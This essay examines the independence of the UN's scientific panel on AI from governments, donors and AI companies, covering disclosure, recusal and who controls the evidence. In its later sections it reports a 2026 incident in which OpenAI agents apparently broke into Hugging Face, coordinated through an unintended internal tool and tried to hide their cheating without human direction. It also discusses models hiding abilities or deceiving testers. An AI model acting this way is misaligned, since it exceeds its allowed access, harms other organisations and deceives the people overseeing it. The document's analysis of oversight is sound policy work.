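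As a compromise, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to give "due consideration" to governments' nominees, and asked the co-chairs to hear the Assembly's views up to twice a year. Governments can therefore press the panel in public. India's ambassador to the UN did so on 19 June, asking for strict adherence to the mandate and "equal attention" to how developing countries could benefit from AI (Parvathaneni, 2026, *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs of the Independent International Scientific Panel*). He also wanted the panel to stay impartial and avoid political negotiation.

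Those requests are hard to reconcile. If the evidence for a harm is much better than the evidence for the matching benefit, a panel that gives both the same space is following an instruction about emphasis. The UN panel defined balance differently in its report, as weighing data "without undue bias towards optimism or pessimism". The report came out twelve days after India's statement, and most of the text was probably finished before the statement, so its passages on benefits are not good evidence of a concession to India.

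At the end of its July report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", an offer that goes beyond what governments obtained in the resolution. It didn't explain whether a task needs a vote of the Assembly, or whether the panel's members could refuse one. Taking requests would make the panel more useful, because governments know which decisions they face. It would be safer if the panel published every request and its reasons for accepting or declining it.

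Governments set no working rules for the AI panel. The climate and biodiversity panels each have a plenary, a meeting of all their member governments, which sets rules on conflicts of interest, decision-making and the approval of reports. Oweke writes that governments couldn't agree on detailed principles for the AI panel and so adopted a vague resolution out of political expediency. In February 2026 the UK's representative urged the new members to "agree between themselves" how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

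The resolution lets the members write their own rules of procedure, which protects them from governments. The members published a disclaimer about their consensus in July, but they don't appear to have published any rules by early October. Until they do, outsiders can't tell whether a government or an official has interfered improperly, because nobody has defined proper involvement.

The members have some legal protection. As UN experts on mission, they have promised not to seek or accept instructions from any government, and they have immunity from legal action over what they say or write in that role. The International Court of Justice considered this status in 1989, after Romania stopped Dumitru Mazilu, a Romanian, from traveling to Geneva to present a report on human rights and youth that a UN body had asked him to write. The court advised that an expert's immunities apply even against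 his own country, unless that country has made a valid reservation. However, the opinion didn't get Mazilu to Geneva. Legal status also doesn't protect a member from pressure when their university depends on a ministry for grants.

### Civilian AI only

Negotiators made the military exclusion more explicit during the talks. The opening paragraph of a June 2025 draft, then under discussion in the UN General Assembly, placed only the Global Digital Compact's commitments in the non-military domain. The opening paragraph of the version they adopted in August limits the panel's own activities to that domain.

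The panel's mandate excludes military matters, but the same AI system can be useful to a hospital, a criminal and an army, so the panel can assess only part of some subjects. It interprets the exclusion as also covering the misuse of chemical and biological technology where this concerns the military. It can therefore assess whether AI helps a terrorist make a pathogen but not whether AI helps a state's weapons programme do so, although a public health minister needs to know about both.

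On cybersecurity, the July report mentions the "malicious application" of open models and cites Anthropic's account of a spying campaign. Anthropic had blamed the campaign on a Chinese state-sponsored group, but the panel doesn't mention a state in that passage. A reader can't tell whether the members were observing their mandate, avoiding a quarrel or just making a technical point.

The exclusion of military AI is the most transparent limit that governments have placed on the panel. The members quote the restriction and state what they left out because of it, so readers know to look elsewhere for an assessment of military AI. Governments would damage readers' trust more by quietly discouraging a topic.

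### The secretariat and the donors

Oweke reports that governments didn't want to give the secretariat of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. UN bodies with roles in AI compete for donors' money and sometimes lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates. The General Assembly therefore asked the Secretary-General to draw on staff from across the UN system. But the panel says that the office and its head, Amandeep Gill, coordinate the secretariat, which includes members from two other UN agencies.

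The July report lists nine people from the technology office, including Gill, as secretariat staff. The United Nations (2026) also names the office as part of the joint secretariat for the Global Dialogue, so the same officials may help the scientists write their findings and the diplomats discuss them. This makes coordination easier, but the office has an interest in findings that give the UN more to do.

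The panel has partly dealt with this problem. Its drafting assistants answer to the panel on content and to the United Nations University on administration. The July report describes no such arrangement for the rapporteurs, who come from bodies such as UNESCO and the UN's telecommunications agency. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) calls for a clear firewall between the scientific work and the secretariat. The panel's recommendation of a UN platform as a promising option shows why a firewall might be useful. The members could have come up with that recommendation themselves, and a firewall would let them prove it.

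The donors named in the report are the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from the technology sector. The secretariat thanks them as partners without whom the panel "would not have been able to carry out its responsibilities". If so, losing one large donor might stop the work. Tucker and colleagues pointed out that the panel hasn't published how much each donor gave, how much of that was in kind, or whether any conditions applied.

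Spain co-led the negotiations on the founding resolution with Costa Rica, offered to host the panel's first in-person meeting and is listed among the donors. A government can do all this because it wants good science, and there is no evidence that Spain asked for anything in return. Citizens of the three donor countries hold four of the forty seats, but the Assembly appointed them under the same rules as the other members.

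The larger problem is unequal funding. Rich countries had opposed giving all governments a formal channel of influence, and three rich countries then paid for much of the work. Funding is also a channel of influence, and few developing countries can afford to use it. Tucker and colleagues proposed pooling contributions so that nobody could match a donor to a particular piece of work. Paying the panel from the UN's regular budget would go further, but it would let every government, including hostile ones, try to cut the panel's funding each year.

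### The vote on the members

The General Assembly would normally have approved the Secretary-General's list without a vote, but the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports that the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly appointed all forty members by 117 votes to 2. Paraguay joined the United States in voting against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The Associated Press (2026), in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence*, called this overwhelming, which is true of the votes cast, but 72 of the UN's 193 members didn't vote.

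Ukraine supported the panel but objected to one expert, whom Russia had nominated. Ukraine's representative said the expert had close links with Russian institutions, including a role in managing a leading state-owned bank, which raised a concern about a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine couldn't withhold support from one person without withholding it from all forty. Members have to disclose such interests to the UN, but the public can't see the declarations and so can't judge the complaint.

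All forty terms end on 11 February 2029. The Assembly didn't say whether members may serve again, so members who want another term may have a reason not to annoy the governments that nominated them. A single, longer, non-renewable term would remove that reason. Guterres leaves office at the end of 2026, and his successor will draw up the next list if the Assembly keeps the panel after reviewing it.

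The United States objected to the panel itself. Its representative called the panel and the Global Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence" and told the UN not to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. Six months earlier, the United States had let the founding resolution pass without a vote. It could have demanded one, as it did at the same sitting for a text on cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, when it cast the only vote against that text.

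The complaint about regulation misdescribes the panel, which can't make rules for anyone, but it is harder to dismiss as a prediction of where the panel's work might lead. In July Maria Ressa, speaking as a co-chair, told UN News that no country could deal with the technology alone and that the UN was the body that could. "Now the question is, will its Member States move?" she said. An American official who suspected that the science would be used to argue for UN authority could quote these remarks about what governments should do.

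The United States also declined to back the 2026 Safety Report, as Bengio confirmed, although it had backed the first full edition a year earlier. Within about two months, it had announced its exit from the climate panel, where governments control every line of the summary; withheld support from the Safety Report, where they can comment but not decide; and voted against a UN panel that doesn't need their approval for its text. Giving governments more control over the text evidently doesn't secure American support. But one administration made all three decisions, and a later one might care more about having a say.

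### What governments have done with the findings

If governments use only the findings they helped to write, the AI panels have given up influence in return for independence. Evidence of influence would include a government citing a finding as its reason for a decision or abandoning a position after reading the report, or a negotiator describing how a finding changed a draft. A meeting held after a report comes out is not evidence by itself.

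The panel had a large audience at the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. More than 3,000 people took part, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The research institute IISD described the panel's report as an evidence base that governments could use to build policy.

The recurring themes in the co-chairs' summary of the meeting were the global divide in AI, skills and infrastructure, human rights and children, and international cooperation. The panel had written about all of these, but the summary would probably have had much the same themes if the panel had published nothing. The General Assembly had put most of them on the Dialogue's agenda in August 2025, before the panel had any members, and developing countries had been asking for help with skills and infrastructure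 throughout the negotiations. Governments could also form their views at other meetings that summer. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) lists the Dialogue as one of several meetings within about six weeks, including a G7 summit where AI executives met the leaders.

The declaration of 21 September is a better candidate, because it contains specific demands. The Greek news site Enikos, following Politico, reports that its 22 signatories want independent evaluators to test companies' models before release, with enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider creating an international institution to oversee AI, but they don't call for a pause. Pajhwok Afghan News' *20 countries call for international body to oversee AI* (2026) instead counts 20 countries and the European Union as signatories.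 Neither the United States nor China signed.

The declaration's demands for testing and access match weaknesses that the panel described in July. But the panel cited a 2024 paper in which Stephen Casper and colleagues had already argued that auditors need more access to models. The declaration also refers to the Hugging Face break-in, which governments could have read about in the companies' reports in August. The panel published its brief on the incident on the day of the declaration, and dpa-AFX, which covered both, reported no link between them.

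The signatories' caution about the UN suggests how much the choice of institution matters. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, who launched the declaration with Norway's prime minister, told Politico that he would prefer a body within the UN, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea just because of its link to the UN. If he is right about that risk, some governments may discount the panel's findings because of who publishes them, and giving those governments a vote on the wording wouldn't help.

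No government has yet clearly changed course because of the UN panel's work, so claims of success are premature. But this doesn't show that independence has reduced the panel's influence, since the July report is three months old and the climate panel took years to gain its place in negotiations.

Governments have also limited what can follow from the panel's reports. In a later draft from June 2025, published by the United Nations, negotiators planned talks on a General Assembly resolution on AI governance, to be adopted before the review of the Global Digital Compact. In the final text, they asked the co-chairs of the second Dialogue only to seek "common understandings" on priorities. Even a finding that every government accepted would therefore go through a weaker process than some had wanted.

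Those co-chairs could still get some of the benefits of government approval without its drawbacks. Before the New York meeting in May 2027, they could ask each government to state in writing which of the panel's main findings it accepts, which it disputes and why. No government could delete a sentence, but others could quote its recorded position back to it. If a government later changed its answer and cited the panel's evidence as the reason, that would document the panel's influence.

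## Independence from AI companies

Tony Oweke wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments quarrelled over their own influence on the UN panel but widely agreed that it needed protection from large technology companies. The United Nations describes the members as "independent of any government, company or institution". Guterres called the panel "fully independent" when he announced their names. The CTV News story that quoted him also named members from Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Experts who work for a company don't necessarily speak for it, so a minister needs to know what kinds of influence to look for and what would count as evidence of each.

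### What it takes to prove capture

Capture is a lasting shift of a public body's work towards the interests of those it is meant to assess. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), thought that people diagnose it far too easily, often just because a regulator has done something an industry likes. They wanted anyone alleging capture to do three things:

1. Describe what the public interest required, in a form that others can dispute.
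2. Show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest.
3. Show that the industry intended this, and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused much of the shift.

Carpenter and Moss were writing about regulators, but for a scientific panel, the first step would be to describe the conclusions a fair reading of the evidence would have supported.

Even detailed records of industry funding may not prove that it biased a study. In 1967 three Harvard nutrition researchers published a review of diet and heart disease in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that played down the role of sugar and emphasised fat. In 2016 Cristin Kearns and two colleagues used old letters to show that a sugar trade body had paid the researchers $6,500 for the review, set its objective, supplied articles and seen drafts. The review disclosed none of this. They also found that the reviewers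 had judged studies that linked heart disease to sugar more harshly than studies that linked it to fat.

Those letters make the industry's intent clear, but they don't establish whether the trade body changed the review's conclusions. David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer replied in *Science* in 2018 that the reviewers already held these views, and that journals at the time didn't expect authors to declare their funding.

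Nobody has comparable evidence about the UN panel. It has published no drafts, so outsiders can't see whether a passage became milder, and no company letters have surfaced. Tucker and colleagues criticised the panel for not publishing its members' interests, but said that this "is not evidence of capture". The July report also has passages unfavourable to companies, such as a warning that dominant AI firms may charge "significant rents". These passages don't rule out capture, because an earlier draft could have been harsher.

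Critics often use "capture" for three other problems, which call for different remedies:

| Problem | Example | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A member assesses a product that her employer sells | She steps aside |
| Shared outlook | Members trained alongside company researchers and find the same questions interesting | Members from other fields |
| Dependence on information | A panel learns of a model's failures only if its maker reports them | Access that the maker can't refuse |

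The climate panel's policy does not treat a strongly held opinion as a conflict of interest unless the person stands to gain from it. Under that rule, Yoshua Bengio's long-standing worry about loss of control over AI is at most a shared outlook, and so is an economist's long-standing doubt about it.

### Members with company ties

Oweke counted four members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a tenth of the total, whose main jobs were at large US technology firms. He didn't name them, but going by the panel's published biographies, the description fits Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Microsoft, Joëlle Barral of Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel of Meta and Silvio Savarese of Salesforce.

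His count leaves out firms that are smaller or not American. Andrei Neznamov is a managing director at Sberbank, a Russian bank that also develops AI models. Román Orús is chief scientific officer of Multiverse Computing, Awa Bousso Dramé runs CoastGIS, and Tuka Alhanai is a founding partner of Ghamut, an AI services firm. Vukosi Marivate and Piotr Sankowski co-founded AI companies. Jian Wang founded Alibaba Cloud but now directs a research laboratory. Including these seven, at least eleven of the forty members have or had ties to a technology company.

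Some ties are more worrying than others. Tadesse runs a laboratory in Kenya that works with governments and charities, which is very different from deciding when Microsoft releases a product. A small firm that adapts other companies' models may want stricter rules for the companies that make them.

A university post doesn't guarantee distance from industry. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla found that, among computer scientists at four leading North American universities whose funding they could trace, more than half had taken money from large technology companies. Oweke argues that such funding steers research towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel that only synthesises existing research will have the same gap, even if none of its members has taken a company's money.

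One sentence in the July report shows why company ties matter even if nobody has misbehaved. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that an AI health assistant in "a national digital health application" had sorted patients with 93% accuracy, compared with 85% for a "comparable foreign solution". The sentence doesn't name the product, and its only source is a trade-press item about an assistant from SberHealth. SberHealth belongs to the same group as Neznamov's employer, and the assistant runs on the group's GigaChat model.

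There is no evidence that Neznamov suggested or wrote the sentence, and another member may have found the figure. But the panel doesn't publish its members' interests or a record of who worked on which passage, so a reader who follows the reference can't rule out his involvement, and Neznamov can't easily disprove it.

### Disclosure and recusal

As UN experts on mission, the members promised not to take instructions from their employers or from governments. This helps if a manager tries to dictate a paragraph, but it does less to counter ordinary loyalty, since an employee can know what her employer would like the report to say without being told.

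Tucker and colleagues compared how other bodies disclose interests. Their recusal rules differ as well:

| Body | Who sees the declarations | What can follow |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database | The agency limits the expert's role, and bars current drug-company employees from its committees |
| World Health Organization (WHO) | WHO staff, who disclose relevant interests around meetings and in reports | Staff can limit the expert's part or exclude them |
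| Climate panel | A standing committee, in confidence | The expert must resolve the conflict or may have to leave the role |
| UN AI panel | The UN | No published rule |

Disclosure tells readers about a panel member's interest but, unlike recusal, lets the member take part in the decision. This matters because people are bad at correcting for interests they know about. In an experiment that Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore published in 2005, volunteers guessed the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers paid for accurate guesses suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20, or about $24 when they had to disclose how they were paid. The volunteers discounted the advice, but by too little.

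The experiment is a good reason to require more than disclosure, although guessing the value of coins is not much like writing a scientific report, and panel members can challenge one another. Tucker and colleagues asked for both disclosure and recusal, with a standing committee to apply the recusal rules.

The September brief on the Hugging Face break-in would have been a natural occasion for recusal. The agents belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI, and Google and Meta compete with it. A strict recusal rule would have kept Tadesse, Barral and Nickel from drafting the brief, leaving the other 37 members to write it. Barral, at least, doesn't seem to have avoided the subject, since she answered a reporter's question about extreme risks on the day the brief was released.

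A panel can still draw on the knowledge of recused members. The European Medicines Agency lets a specialist with a conflict of interest answer a committee's questions as an expert witness, but not take part in its conclusions. The WHO's cancer agency similarly invites specialists with conflicts to share their knowledge at its meetings, but they can't draft the text on cancer data or help decide whether a substance causes cancer.

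### Whether industry experts should serve

The best precedent for including industry members on a panel comes from the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments had agreed to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators, foams and fluids for cleaning circuit boards, and then needed to know whether industry could manage without CFCs entirely. A technology panel with committees for each use answered this question, and many of the members worked for companies that made or bought the chemicals.

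In 1989 the panel reported that it was technically feasible to cut the main CFCs by at least 95% by 2000, despite the obvious fear that its members would call every cut impossible. The next year governments agreed to phase them out completely by that date. Edward Parson, whose *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) is a detailed history of the treaty, gave the technology assessments much of the credit for its rapid tightening.

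It helped that electronics companies wanted clean circuit boards and didn't care whether a CFC cleaned them, and that chemical producers such as DuPont expected to sell the substitutes. Experts from rival firms could also contradict anyone who called a working alternative impossible. The method worked less smoothly for methyl bromide, a pesticide used to fumigate soil. Growers had less to gain from a replacement, and experts disagreed over which alternatives were good enough.

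The treaty also had atmospheric scientists on a separate panel assess how badly the ozone layer was damaged, while the industry experts identified what could replace the chemicals. The UN's AI panel has one membership for all questions, so a company employee can help judge both how a safeguard works and how dangerous the product is without it.

Unlike DuPont, AI developers also have no harmless substitute ready to sell in place of frontier models, and stricter rules could delay their main product. Hospitals, banks and software makers that buy AI are more like the electronics companies of 1989, because they want a tool that works and they can change suppliers. If the UN wants more industry experts, it would do better to recruit from these buyers first.

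The case for excluding developers' employees is that the panel can question them without giving them seats. Companies can also be heard elsewhere. Common Dreams, citing Axios, reported that a UN agency was convening a separate AI for Good Global Commission, co-chaired by Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, with the heads of Amazon and Nvidia among its members. Executives speak openly for their companies there, so the results are not an independent assessment.

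But excluding industry members would deprive the panel of expertise. Few outsiders have run safety tests inside a frontier company, and people who have can spot a misleading result that a professor would accept. Exclusion also wouldn't have prevented the sugar industry's influence, since its reviewers were all academics. It would be better to keep some industry members, bar them from drafting findings about their employers and their employers' close partners or rivals, and publish every member's interests, including the professors'.

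### Money

The UN panel's named donors include no companies. The only private donor named is the Omidyar Network Fund, whose wealth comes from Pierre Omidyar, eBay's founder. Tucker and colleagues found it awkward that a panel that warns about concentrated AI power takes money from a fund "rooted in technology-sector wealth".

Omidyar's role is awkward, though eBay is not a frontier AI developer and his network has also paid for work critical of large technology companies. Tech Policy Press, which published the objection, has itself received Omidyar money, which evidently didn't stop it from publishing criticism of his role. It discloses the funding in a line under the article. Such a line is easy to add and lets readers judge for themselves.

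The panel could usefully add such lines about its co-chairs. The Omidyar Network invested in Maria Ressa's news site Rappler in 2015 and gave its stake to Rappler's managers in 2018, long before the panel existed. LawZero, the non-profit research group that Bengio co-leads, announced in 2025 that its backers included Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, and a foundation set up by Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt. Neither tie shows that a donor influenced a finding, and both are public, but a minister would have to know where to look for them.

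How much a funder gives also matters. If Omidyar paid for one meeting, the panel could do without its money next year, but if it paid for most of the drafting, members might hesitate to offend it, even if nobody at the fund ever asked them for anything.

### Who controls the evidence

Even if the panel had no company employees and took no private money, it would still rely on evidence that companies control. As the panel complained in July, companies largely design their own safety tests, and AI has nothing like the independent assessment required for medicines and aircraft.

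Suppose a university team wants to find out whether an unreleased model can hide a dangerous ability. It needs several things from the company:

- The model itself, early enough to finish the work before release.
- A version without the usual safeguards, because a refusal doesn't show that the model lacks the ability.
- The model's written reasoning, in case it mentions that it is being tested.
- Its internal activity, which may reveal deception that the written reasoning leaves out.
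- Permission to publish the results, including the embarrassing ones.

The company can refuse any of these. If it withholds the internal activity, the team may truthfully report that it found no deception, even though it had no way to detect any. If the company grants everything except permission to publish, the panel will never see the result and may assume the research was never done.

Access has improved in places. For its first Frontier Risk Report, in May 2026, METR tested internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and could read the models' written reasoning and see non-public evidence about the control of agents. In return, each company received a private report and the right to approve non-public evidence. That is reasonable for a small organisation that cannot demand anything, but companies can more easily approve evidence that flatters them.

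In August 2025 METR agreed that OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its report on GPT-5 before publication, because OpenAI had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this at the front of the report, so readers could decide how much it mattered, and added that it wasn't true of any other report on its website.

The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission demand access to general-purpose models to evaluate them. The UN panel has no such power, but it would benefit if others could test models without asking the companies for permission.

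Tucker and colleagues argued that the panel can't call developers' self-assessment a weakness and then base its own claims about AI's capabilities on "developer-produced and developer-adjacent evidence" without saying how it corrects for this. They gave test scores and the doubling time of task lengths as examples.

AI companies have financial ties to some of the tests used to measure their models. OpenAI paid Epoch AI to develop FrontierMath, owns most of the problems and has had access to many of the answers, though it promised not to train its models on them. Epoch didn't disclose the funding until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the test, and later admitted that it should have been more open with the mathematicians who wrote the problems. The UN panel took its scores on Humanity's Last Exam from Scale AI, a company that sells data to AI developers and is 49% owned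 by Meta. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, but the panel published them without mentioning any of it.

The objection about independence is weaker for METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete. METR sets and scores its own tasks, and anyone with enough money could repeat much of the work on models already on sale. The term "developer-adjacent" wrongly implies that METR is almost part of OpenAI.

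Readers can also weigh a company's statements by whether they serve its interests. Developers usually benefit from looking capable and careful, so a company's claim that its model performs very well needs more checking than its admission that the model broke into someone else's computers. An admission can still be incomplete, so it is safer to treat it as the minimum of what happened.

Failures that never leave a company are harder to allow for. A LessWrong commentary, *Anthropic isn’t talking in that much detail in public*, calls it fortunate that the agents in the Hugging Face break-in attacked another company, because that is "the only reason we know" about OpenAI's internal failures. This may be too strong, since companies do report some of their own failures. But a panel can count only the incidents that companies disclosed or somebody else noticed, and it can't tell how many are missing.

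### Where the September brief got its facts

The web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* lists as sources disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research. The page doesn't match each fact to a source, but readers can infer many of the sources from who was in a position to know each fact.

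| What the panel reported | Who could know it | What it depended on |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face | Its own records |
| The intruders were OpenAI's agents | OpenAI, perhaps with Hugging Face's help | Mostly OpenAI's records |
| About 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files | METR, which published the figures | Records of activity on OpenAI's systems |
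| Agents tried to hide their cheating | OpenAI, and outsiders it let in | The agents' actions and written reasoning |
| No human directed the individual steps | OpenAI, and outsiders it let in | Logs from the training and test runs |

Only the account in the first row, Hugging Face's, is free of OpenAI's control. Hugging Face had no reason to protect the company that had attacked it, so its account is a valuable check. However, it could see only its own side of the break-in.

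The other rows include the findings that matter most to the panel's argument. dpa-AFX, citing the brief, reported that the agents coordinated through an internal software tool not designed for that purpose, and that their activity extended to an OpenAI research cluster. Common Dreams quoted a passage listing failures in "network isolation, credential handling, monitoring, and response". Outsiders can't observe any of this without the company's internal records.

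METR's involvement makes these findings much stronger than a company statement, because its staff could compare OpenAI's account with the evidence they saw. How much stronger depends on whether OpenAI chose the records, how long METR had to examine them, and who could approve the text. The panel's page for the brief doesn't include any of these terms. The members could add them to the next version in a short paragraph without changing any findings.

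### A label for each finding

The panel could mark where each important finding comes from, using one of three labels:

- Developer only: a company is reporting on its own product or work, and no outsider has checked the claim.
- Outsider with developer access: somebody else did the work, but needed a model, records or permission that the developer could have refused.
- Fully independent: no AI developer could have stopped the work or its publication.

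If a finding has several sources, its label should reflect the least independent source that is necessary to support it. A product that any customer can buy doesn't count as special access.

| Finding in the July report | Source | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AI developers use AI to generate 75% of their new code | Google's chief executive, about Google | Developer only |
| The length of tasks that agents can complete doubles every four to seven months | METR, with early access to some models | Outsider with developer access |
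| AI had near-zero effects on employment, hours and wages in Denmark | Economists, using surveys and official records | Fully independent |

The first finding shows how filling in the label can help. The panel wrote that "AI developers" reportedly generate 75% of new code with AI, but its source is a post by Sundar Pichai for Google's annual cloud conference. The post covers only Google, which sells AI coding tools to the people he was addressing. Anyone filling in the label would have noticed both problems and probably written "Google says" instead.

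METR's trend is a borderline case. Much of the series uses models that anyone could buy, and the trend would probably look similar without the other models. But judging whether progress is speeding up depends on results from the newest models, and METR tested some of those before their release. The middle label is therefore safer, with a note about which results needed special access.

For the Danish study, Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official employment records, which no AI company could have withheld. An independent study can still be wrong, because surveys can miss people who use AI without telling anyone. A finding from Denmark also may not hold in other countries, such as Nigeria.

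The SberHealth figure wouldn't fit any label yet, because the panel didn't say who ran the tests. The panel could accurately label it "origin unclear," so that members know to find out who ran them or drop the sentence.

The label should not indicate quality, and it does not show who funded the work, so FrontierMath would need a note about OpenAI's funding even when Epoch ran the test itself. Labelling the July report's 386 references at five minutes each would take about 32 hours, or less than two working days for each of the three people who helped with editing and drafting. The panel could start with the twenty or so findings in its executive summary, which a minister is most likely to read.
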